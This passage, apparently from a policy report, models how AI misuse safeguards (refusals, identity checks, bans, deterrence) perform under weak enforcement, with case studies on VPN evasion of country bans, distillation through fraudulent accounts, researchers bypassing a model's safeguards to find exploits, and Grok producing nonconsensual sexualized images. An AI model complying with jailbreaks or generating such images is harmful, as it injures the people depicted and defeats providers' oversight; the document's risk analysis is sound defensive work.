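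Freezing stolen money lowers G instead of raising p. The FBI froze $679 million in 2025, about 3% of the nearly $21 billion in losses that Americans reported that year. Freezing works best when a victim reports the transfer quickly. The widow in Auckland believed for weeks that she had made an investment, and by the time she called her bank, the money would probably have been gone.

Companies can sue offenders without waiting for a prosecutor. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI service and had sold others the means to make harmful images with it. A court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and the company later named defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Unlike the booter and sextortion cases, this one directly concerns AI misuse.

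When the defendant is abroad, a civil suit is mainly useful against the companies whose services he uses, because it can't send anyone to prison and he can often ignore the judgment. If a man in Phnom Penh hosts a fake investment site on an American server, a court in California can order the hosting company to hand over his payment records and take the site down, whatever the Cambodian police do.

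## Recalculating risk when enforcement cannot be assumed

A threat model usually describes attackers by their skill, money and aims. A fraudster in Phnom Penh and one in Auckland could be identical in all three, yet a ban or the fear of prison may stop one and not the other. A provider with users worldwide should add three variables to its threat model:

- where the attacker can operate, or appear to operate
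- what the victim's country can do to limit the harm
- how long the offender stays free to try again

These variables fit into existing methods. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies should base their misuse limits on expected harm and account for the conditions under which they release a model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds nine models of cyberattacks from the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. The attacker's location affects how many people try and how many succeed. How long attackers remain free affects how often they try, and the victim's country affects the damage.

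### Four safeguards under strong and weak enforcement

The percentages below are invented. Each is the share of would-be misuse that a safeguard stops when it acts independently of the others. Refusals work equally well in both places, while the other three safeguards depend at least partly on enforcement, as in the audit table.

| Safeguard | Stops, strong enforcement | Stops, weak enforcement |
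| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 80% | 80% |
| Identity checks | 50% | 10% |
| Bans | 60% | 20% |
| Deterrence | 50% | 0% |
| **Residual risk** | **2%** | **14.4%** |

The residual risk is the product of the shares that each safeguard misses. It is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02 under strong enforcement and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.144 under weak enforcement. Out of 1,000 would-be attempts, 20 succeed where enforcement is strong and 144 where it is weak, or 7.2 times as many, although the provider runs the same service in both places.

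To get back to 2% under weak enforcement by improving refusals alone, the provider must stop about 97% of attempts instead of 80%, so refusals have to fail about one-seventh as often.

Most attackers may work where enforcement is strong. If one in ten works where it is weak, 3.24% of all attempts succeed, and that tenth accounts for about 44% of the successes. The provider could bring the average back to 2% by raising refusals to about 88% everywhere, but 8.9% of attempts under weak enforcement would still succeed, compared with 1.2% elsewhere. A plan should therefore set a limit for each group as well as for the average.

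### When the same attacker beats every layer

Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. But someone who knows how to buy a verified account probably also knows how to word a request and how to avoid arrest.

In the next table, 80 of every 100 attackers are casual and 20 are professional. The averages are the same as in the strong-enforcement case above.

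| | Casual | Professional | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals stop | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Identity checks stop | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Bans stop | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Deterrence stops | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Attempts that get through | 0.5% | 38.9% | 8.2% |

A provider that tested each safeguard separately would calculate a residual risk of 2% from the four averages. The true risk is 8.2%, and professionals account for 95% of it.

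In the worst case, everyone who gets past the refusals also gets past every other safeguard, and the residual risk is 20% in both places. Correlation can therefore raise the estimate from 2% to 20% under strong enforcement, but only from 14.4% to 20% under weak enforcement. The 2% estimate is less trustworthy because it relies on four safeguards working independently. The estimate for weak enforcement changes less because refusals already account for most of the reduction in risk there.

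Safeguards can also share a technical weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates attacks on an assistant by people who type instructions meant to override its rules. Four layers of defence cut the success rate from 40% to 6%, but also blocked 4.9% of harmless traffic. According to the book, this arithmetic fails when layers share a model family or are weak in the same language. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, so a trick that works on the model might also work on the classifier, and a request in Khmer might get past both. If refusals stop only 70% of requests in the languages of a country with weak enforcement, the residual risk there rises from 14.4% to 21.6%.

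The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers of safeguards, but cautions that such methods are unlikely to be enough by themselves because they focus on preventing accidents. Attackers deliberately look for gaps in safeguards. Providers should therefore test the layers together, by having the testers who got past the identity check try to get past the model's refusals too, and should report how many succeed at both.

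### Attackers who choose their location

An attacker can also choose the conditions he works under. A man in Auckland who signs up with a foreign phone number and a disguised network address faces the weaker identity checks and bans, but he still lives near police who could arrest him. His chance of getting through is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 7.2%. To reach 14.4%, he would have to move or be confident that the disguise makes him untraceable.

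If 10 of 100 attackers live under weak enforcement, 30 pretend to, and 60 do neither, the residual risk is 4.8%, compared with 3.24% if nobody pretends. The provider's logs would show 40 attackers in the country with weak enforcement, though 30 of them have never been there. Anyone who built a threat model from those logs would overestimate crime in that country and underestimate it in Auckland.

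The share of attackers who lie about their location will also change in response to the safeguards. If the provider tightens checks on New Zealand accounts, more attackers will claim to be somewhere else. The risk model should therefore use the weakest conditions an attacker can easily obtain, which may not be those of the country where the attacker lives.

### Time at liberty and the victim's country

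Residual risk is a share of attempts, so a provider needs more information to estimate the harm. For fraud, the yearly loss is

*offenders × attempts each makes × share that succeeds × money taken × share the victim's side can't save.*

Take 100 would-be fraudsters who each make ten attempts a month while they are free, and steal $1,000 each time they succeed. Under strong enforcement they are free for an average of six months of the year, and under weak enforcement for all twelve. Banks and police save 25% of the money in one victim's country and 10% in the other. With the residual risks of 2% and 14.4%, the yearly losses are:

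| | Victim's side saves 25% | Victim's side saves 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offenders under strong enforcement | $90,000 | $108,000 |
| Offenders under weak enforcement | $1,296,000 | $1,555,200 |

The offender's location changes the loss by a factor of 14.4, while the victim's location changes it by a factor of only 1.2. The top right figure is probably too low, because an offender stays free longer if his victims have nobody to report to.

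The inputs for strong enforcement are also generous, since few online frauds lead to a charge even in England and Wales. If strong enforcement deters no one and offenders stay free all year, the loss in the top left cell rises to $360,000. Losses under weak enforcement are then 3.6 times those under strong enforcement, down from 14.4 times, and the remaining difference comes entirely from identity checks and bans.

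In this calculation, time at liberty ends when the offender is arrested or gives up. It doesn't adjust for the days he loses while replacing an account, because the percentage for bans already does. A provider that uses the ban model's share of time active should leave that percentage out to avoid counting the ban twice.

Victim-side capacity makes little difference in the example because fraud victims everywhere seldom recover much of their money. A provider that measures harm by adding up dollars will give too little weight to poor victims, since a stolen $1,000 is several months' pay for many workers in Cambodia.

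Potential victims can do more about cyberattacks, such as installing security updates, keeping backups and having someone to call at night. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Users can't install an update before it ships, but those who delay installing it stay exposed for longer.

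The capacity to respond to attacks can also run out. Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a flood of critical vulnerabilities in October 2026 strained the specialists who do this work. A country that relies on the same few foreign firms as everyone else may find them busy when it needs them, so a planner shouldn't assume that help available on an ordinary day will also be available during a worldwide emergency.

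### From red-team hours to estimated harm

A developer can measure how long people take to get past refusals, even though it can't directly observe what share of misuse those refusals stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use those times to estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

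Experts write a set of requests that someone trying to misuse the model would need it to answer. A red team tries to get those answers, and the developer records how many hours each member spends per fulfilled request. The developer then extends the results into a curve, E(r), which gives the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

The curve goes into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which calculates yearly risk as

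R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The chance that a person succeeds after working for time t is p(t), and f(t) is the distribution of time people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

In the formula, safeguards make the same progress take longer. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the added delay. The chance of success after r requests is the same, but fewer people persist that long. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI assistant, and doesn't deploy the model if the remaining risk is above its threshold.

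During the main test, the developer doesn't ban red team members, because constant bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, it tells members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores. A separate team sets the size of that penalty by trying to get around the identity check, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't use.

The risk then depends on how long it takes to replace an account. In an invented case, a novice needs 400 hours with an unguarded assistant and 900 hours with no assistant. Safeguards add an hour to each of the 50 answers he needs, and the provider bans him ten times along the way. For simplicity, anyone who puts in the necessary hours succeeds, and the share of people willing to work for at least t hours is e^(−t/300).

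| Situation | Hours needed | Successes per 100 attempts | Added by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 900 | 5 | 0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 400 | 26 | 21 |
| Safeguards, new account takes 20 hours | 650 | 11 | 6 |
| Safeguards, new account takes 10 minutes | 452 | 22 | 17 |

A developer whose threshold is ten added successes per 100 attempts can release the model in the third case but not in the fourth, even though the red team found the same weaknesses in the model's refusals both times.

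Clymer and colleagues use login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, as their example of an identity check. They expect a banned novice to have difficulty opening new accounts and to arouse suspicion when he tries. That assumption is reasonable in the United States but not where a shop sells verified accounts. They also suggest that a developer needs to test a given set of identity checks only once. A service open to the world should repeat the test in several countries and again when the price of a false identity changes.

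The uplift model assumes that an assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, which complicates the test when a novice can spend money instead. If he buys his ten replacement accounts for $200 each, he spends $2,000 of his $30,000 and hardly any time. The developer has to convert that cost into hours or add a limit on spending.

Each of the three new variables changes a term already in the formula. Cheap accounts lower E(r), weak deterrence raises a, and poor preparation in the victim's country raises D. A person who fails and stays free can try again, which also raises a. The second attempt benefits from what they learned in the first, which conflicts with the model's assumption that attempts are independent.

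### Fraud is frequent, catastrophe need happen only once

A provider can manage fraud by looking at average results because thousands of attempts give it data and it can correct one month's mistakes in the next. An arrest made after ten people have been defrauded may also still protect others.

An attack that kills thousands of people offers no such second chance. Developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. Punishment and bans may both come too late to stop one. If they do, only refusals and identity checks remain in the four-layer example, and the residual risk is 10% under strong enforcement and 18% under weak enforcement. The risk under weak enforcement is then 1.8 times the risk under strong enforcement, compared with 7.2 times with all four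 layers.

Neither figure is close to good enough. With ten independent attempts a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% where enforcement is strong and 86% where it is weak. To reduce that chance to 1%, refusals would have to stop 99.8% of attempts under strong enforcement and 99.9% under weak enforcement. The developer has almost the same job in both places, which is to build far better refusals and classifiers.

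The example safety case allows the developer a month to respond when risk rises. In one of its simulations, risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly. For those, a provider can't count on fixing a broken safeguard in time.

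Cyberattacks can belong to either category. A gang's weekly extortion of small firms can be assessed by average harm, while an attack on a hospital network or power grid may need the stricter treatment.

### How long a provider's controls matter

All these calculations assume the attacker needs the provider's model. That stops being true once an open-weight model can do the same job, so the provider's controls matter for about as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

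Recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about two to seven months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag from the date a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but attackers have no reason to use only American models.

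Cyber skills seem to spread more slowly. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, although Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete.

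These tests may miss something that matters to an attacker. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. The lag on the skill an attacker needs could also differ from any general figure.

When open-weight models do catch up, refusals offer little protection. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks when the non-profit SaferAI tested it. Price isn't much of an obstacle either. One long simulated cyberattack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

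A provider can use the lag to decide whether a control is worth building. For example, a control might cost $4 million and prevent 85% of the $1 million in harm that a new capability would otherwise cause each month. If every attacker switches as soon as an open-weight model catches up, the control prevents $2.55 million in harm with a three-month lag and $5.95 million with a seven-month lag. The lag must last about 4.7 months for the control to pay for itself, or less if some attackers keep using the provider's service out of habit or convenience.

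Open-weight models also write affectionate English, so the lag is already over for love letters. The 14.4% in the example measures how much misuse gets through one provider's safeguards, and a company shouldn't present a fall in that figure as an equal fall in fraud.

For newer and more dangerous skills, AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Countries that can use that time benefit most. A three-month lag helps a bank that repairs its systems in six weeks, but a bank that needs a year will still be exposed when the open-weight model is released. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* against making restricted access the main strategy, especially for longer than a couple of years, but accepts that it may have a place in a broader one. The estimates above support that view. A provider that relies on controlling access should know what will protect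 people after the lag ends.

### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows whether identity checks stop 10% of attackers in a given country or 30%, and multiplying guesses like these only produces a more impressive-looking guess. But a provider that leaves the country out of its model is still guessing, because it assumes that bans and identity checks work as well there as they do at home, which is probably the least accurate guess available.

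It is better to give each input a range and check whether the decision changes. The next table starts from the four safeguards under weak enforcement, where the residual risk is 14.4%, and varies one input at a time.

| Input | Share it might stop | Residual risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 70% to 90% | 21.6% to 7.2% |
| Identity checks | 0% to 30% | 16.0% to 11.2% |
| Bans | 10% to 40% | 16.2% to 10.8% |
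| Deterrence | 0% to 10% | 14.4% to 13.0% |

The residual risk is 27% with every input at its worst and 3.8% with every input at its best. If the provider's limit is 2%, the safeguards are inadequate throughout this range, and more precise data on the quality of a country's identity cards would not change that. If the limit is 10%, whether the safeguards are adequate depends on the inputs. Refusals are the only input that can bring the risk below 10% on its own, so the provider should measure them first. It can test them in the local languages without any data on police or courts.

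*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a fuller version of this test. Experts give a range for each input, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges and calculates the risk for each, which produces a range of possible risks instead of one number. But if the computer draws each input separately, it repeats the mistake of assuming independence. In a country where false documents are cheap, banned users probably also return quickly, so the model should draw low values for identity checks and bans together.

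Publishing the ranges also makes disagreements easier to settle. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues that detailed numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two reviewers who dispute whether Cambodia is "high risk" may find that they differ only on how long a banned user takes to return, which the provider can test.

Even a carefully chosen range can be too narrow. Before an electrical fault in 2008, engineers at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had estimated the largest credible release of helium. The actual flow was substantially larger, and they had to revise both the scenario and the protection (Sakharov, 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*). A provider should likewise revise its scenario and safeguards whenever a banned user returns faster than its worst-case estimate.

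Sometimes the evidence doesn't support even a range. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found too little evidence on biological misuse to set a quantitative minimum. In such cases, a provider should assume that bans, foreign police and deterrence won't reduce risk, and release the model only if the remaining safeguards would be acceptable on their own.

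## Restricting access by country, nationality or local law

A provider that can't tell which users are dangerous may use geography instead. It can refuse service to a whole country, bar people by citizenship, or apply a safeguard only where local law requires it.

| Rule | What the provider must know | Whom it mostly stops | Whom it harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusion by country | Where each user is and, for a company, who owns it | People who don't hide their location and companies that keep to contracts | Honest residents, including those who defend local computer systems |
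| Exclusion by nationality | Each user's citizenship | Foreigners who admit to being foreign | Honest foreigners, or everyone if the provider can't tell users apart |
| Protection that follows local law | What the law says in each country, and where each user is | Users in countries with a clear law | The targets of users everywhere else |

Users can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, and providers rarely learn anyone's citizenship.

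### Country lists and company ownership

Under a contract from Anthropic (2024), customers who access Claude through Google's cloud may use it only in countries that Anthropic supports. By September 2025, companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not use Anthropic's commercial services, according to RTÉ.

Some of these companies signed up through subsidiaries abroad. The Decoder mentions a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that help their owners get around controls on American technology. Anthropic responded in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) by barring any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported country, wherever it operates. That includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country.

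The rule depends on who owns a company, not on its employees' nationality, so in Paris a Chinese engineer can use Claude at a French company but a French engineer at a Chinese-owned company can't.

Anthropic's reason is that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. This is the strongest argument for excluding a whole country, because checking individuals cannot remove this risk. An honest engineer with a genuine passport may still have to hand over what she built with the model.

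To apply the rule, Anthropic has to trace ownership through company registers. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the firm, which is below the rule's threshold. But the Chinese company controls the firm through the holding company, so the rule's wider wording about control would seem to cover the firm. If a register lists a lawyer or a cousin as the owner, Anthropic may never find the Chinese company.

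Exclusion can also create competitors. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) attributes some of the growth of Chinese models to the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products from China. Chinese developers had other reasons to build models, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from the exclusion.

### High-risk jurisdictions in OpenAI's cyber programme

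OpenAI applies stricter rules to its trusted access scheme for security work. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that the company tightened restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions" in July 2026, but Mitchell names no jurisdictions and gives no criteria. The scheme's terms also count helping any sanctioned entity as cyber abuse.

A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it aimed to put these capabilities in the hands of "trusted defenders everywhere". The two policies are compatible only if "everywhere" excludes some places, and applicants need to know which ones.

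OpenAI's own test results give an idea of what an excluded defender loses. The company measured how often its models complied with advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the ordinary model at the time, complied with 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with the lower tier of trusted access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which required the higher tier, complied with 95.0%. OpenAI restricts GPT-5.6-Cyber because attackers would also value this greater compliance.

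A bank in a high-risk jurisdiction may still get help indirectly. The programme's rules, as OpenAI described them, forbid approved users from reselling access or giving it to outside customers, but let them test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation. It seems, then, that an approved security firm abroad could examine the bank's systems, provided the bank isn't under sanctions. The bank would pay a foreign consultant's prices, and its own staff would learn less.

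In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it doesn't expect vetting to prevent all misuse. Restricting access by jurisdiction adds the most protection where vetting is weakest, for instance where an official will confirm a false employer. It adds little against an attacker who can pass as a resident of another country, since he then faces only the vetting for that country.

### Russian operators on a service closed to Russia

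OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models from Russia, yet it has repeatedly found Russian influence operations using them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported banning accounts that ran a covert campaign across Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators appeared to be in Russia, wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian, and connected through VPNs.

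The operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, and hired people in Latin America who seem not to have known whom they worked for. Most of the campaign aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of it seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers and officials had to deny them.

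OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at 5 on a scale of 1 to 6, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But most of the work OpenAI saw was internal reports to an unknown superior, and the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A perfect block on users in Russia might have deprived the campaign of some office help and a few forgeries without ending it.

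A smaller campaign also used VPNs to gain access. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who promoted a fake expert institute, supposedly based in Israel, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. Their posts attracted few views. Since both campaigns got past the country list in the same way, the list can't explain why one reached a large audience and the other didn't.

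The problem extends beyond Russia. The October report also covered operators in Iran, who used VPNs as well. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably came from China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT either. The operators described in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) came back after OpenAI had exposed them a year earlier, and they also made videos with other companies' tools.

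We can't tell from these cases what share of operators the list keeps out, because OpenAI reports only on people it caught after they got in. Some groups may have found a VPN too much trouble, although a group that can set up a false institute probably wouldn't. The list does help with enforcement, because OpenAI can close an account it traces to Russia without first proving what the owner did.

### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

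In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of training their models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs also got around a country list. Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax.

The labs bought access from resellers, and some of the resellers' accounts were on other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, even though it is in an excluded country.

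The largest known campaign came after the ownership rule. Anthropic told US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to have 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. The ownership rule covers Alibaba and its subsidiaries, but the people who opened these accounts presumably didn't give Alibaba's name.

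A limit on each account wouldn't have stopped the campaign, because the accounts averaged only about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day if every account lasted the whole time. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so the provider could see the pattern only by comparing thousands of accounts.

Exclusion did force the labs to pay resellers and hide to get in, though Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of a burden this was. Other users were affected too, because Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters abused most. A student in Nairobi, for example, may now face a stricter check because of what a lab in Shanghai did to get training data.

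The law adds little deterrence here. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Anthropic can close the accounts, but it relies on a contract that the account holders signed under false names.

### The order to bar foreign nationals

A rule based on nationality applies to people wherever they are. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter.

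After the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, and left its other models running. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did this because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

More time would have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom have presumably never shown Anthropic an identity document. A network address shows at best where someone is, so it can't be used to tell a Canadian in Boston from an American there. A driving licence, which Anthropic accepts as proof of identity, usually doesn't show citizenship either.

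Anthropic also sells to companies that build Claude into their own products, and it may know nothing about the people who use those products. It would have to apply a nationality rule to them through its customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig drew this conclusion in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advising developers and their customers to consider internal controls on the nationality of AI users. Under such controls, an employer would have to check its employees' nationality before letting them use a chatbot.

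Anthropic presumably knows its employees' citizenship from its personnel files, so it could have obeyed the part of the order that covered them exactly. Doing so would have locked some of its own engineers out of a model they might have been helping to secure.

The order was also poorly suited to the danger that prompted it. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. A nationality rule would not have stopped an American criminal from using the same method, and a foreign intelligence service could pay an American to open an account.

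Anthropic disputed that the trick was dangerous. It tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the single exploit. Anthropic has an interest in playing down a flaw in its product, but the government did not describe the threat in detail in the letter. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order had no transparent process or technical basis.

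### What the settlement changed

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Foreign partners that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems waited longer than American ones.

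The main change to the product was a new classifier. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the new guardrails as part of Anthropic's agreement with the government.

Anthropic also made commitments to the government:

- Designated agencies get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers on hand during testing.
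- Anthropic notifies the government of significant jailbreaks and misuse, shares the safeguards it builds in response, and provides its threat reports before publication.
- It supplies staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic describes these measures as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so we can't tell which ones the government insisted on. None of them requires Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. The dispute began over a rule about who may use the model and ended with a better filter on what the model will do, which works the same way regardless of the user's nationality.

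The filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and after Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it refused basic questions about biology. These users could still use the rest of the model, whereas the nationality order had cut off everyone's access to it entirely.

Later that month, the government used a different restriction for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, asking the company to limit the model to vetted partners, DW reported. OpenAI had not expected to need government approval for each customer, or to start with only about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company accepted this as a short-term step but objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad.

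A provider can at least enforce a list of approved customers, because it knows everyone on it, but such a list favours organisations already known in Washington. A small country's water company might need the model as much as an American bank does, yet the people approving customers would not think of it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that countries that see Washington cut off access have a strong reason to build their own models or buy from less restrictive suppliers.

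### Grok and the countries that blocked it

In January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, edit photographs to undress people, including children, without their consent. At the peak, Grok did this thousands of times an hour in its public answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

X first restricted some image editing to paying subscribers. Its stated aim was that people who abuse Grok "can be held accountable" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). This safeguard depended on enforcement, and TechSpot found that free users could still edit images through the desktop site and the app.

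Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to Berry (2026), in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*. Indonesia did so on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia followed that weekend. X didn't announce its new limits, which offered protection that depended on local law, until Wednesday 14 January, so the governments weren't responding to them.

X announced two measures, only the second of which depends on local law. It said that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and this applied to all users. It also said it would stop users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as DW quotes it. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* makes the same distinction.

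Neither measure worked well at first. On 15 January the Associated Press found that free users could still reach the editing tool, and a free account in California produced images of people in bikinis. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a think tank's mid-January analysis found nudity or sexual activity in most of the Grok content it examined, though such images aren't always of real people who object. In early February, nine reporters tested whether Grok would make sexualized images of people who objected, for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). It sometimes did, even after they told it that the person did not consent.

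### Why following local law protects the wrong people

X's second measure would leave a gap even if it worked perfectly, because it depends on where the user is, not where the victim is. If a woman lives in a country that bans such images, a former boyfriend who has moved to a country that doesn't can make a picture of her there and send it to everyone she knows. Under this measure, her country's law protects her only from users who are in that country or appear to X to be there.

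Someone whose own country has no law against making the picture is worse off. Her neighbours, classmates and colleagues can all make it, and if one of them does, she has no offence to report. A self-contained safeguard could have made up for the missing law, but X's rule turns the safeguard off in countries without one.

Many people could be in this position, since most countries in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* had no framework on misinformation and violence that AI makes easier. An older law on harassment or indecency may still cover the images, but the company has to decide whether it does. A company that wants to offer the feature has little reason to read a vague law strictly, especially in a country whose prosecutors have never used it.

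Protection can also be weak in rich countries. Bloomberg Government noted that Grok kept operating in the United States with limited government intervention, although California opened an investigation. Some of the governments that got the most from xAI, Grok's developer, were in South-East Asia.

The Philippines was the third country to announce a ban on Grok, according to the Lowy Institute. NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X’s AI Chatbot Grok* (2026) reported that the country said on 21 January it would lift the ban, after xAI promised a local version without the features that allowed deepfakes. Malaysia restored access later that month. Indonesia restored access on 1 February after X promised to comply with Indonesian law, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). Indonesian officials said they would keep checking and could reimpose the ban, according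 to Marketing-Interactive.

Indonesia scores poorly on criminal justice, but it didn't need to convict anyone to block a service. Blocking requires only a regulator that internet companies obey. Winning concessions also requires enough users that the provider wants them back. A country with two million people and an overworked ministry may have neither, so its citizens depend on whatever the provider decides to do for all its users.

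A provider should set its own worldwide minimum against serious harm to people, as X did on paper for edited photographs. It can add local restrictions where the law requires them and human rights standards allow them. The minimum will block some harmless pictures, such as a swimwear company's edited photographs of a model who agreed to them. Applying the strictest national law worldwide would protect the woman in the example, but it would also subject users in Copenhagen to some countries' bans on criticism of the king or any mention of homosexuality.

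### When exclusion is worth its cost

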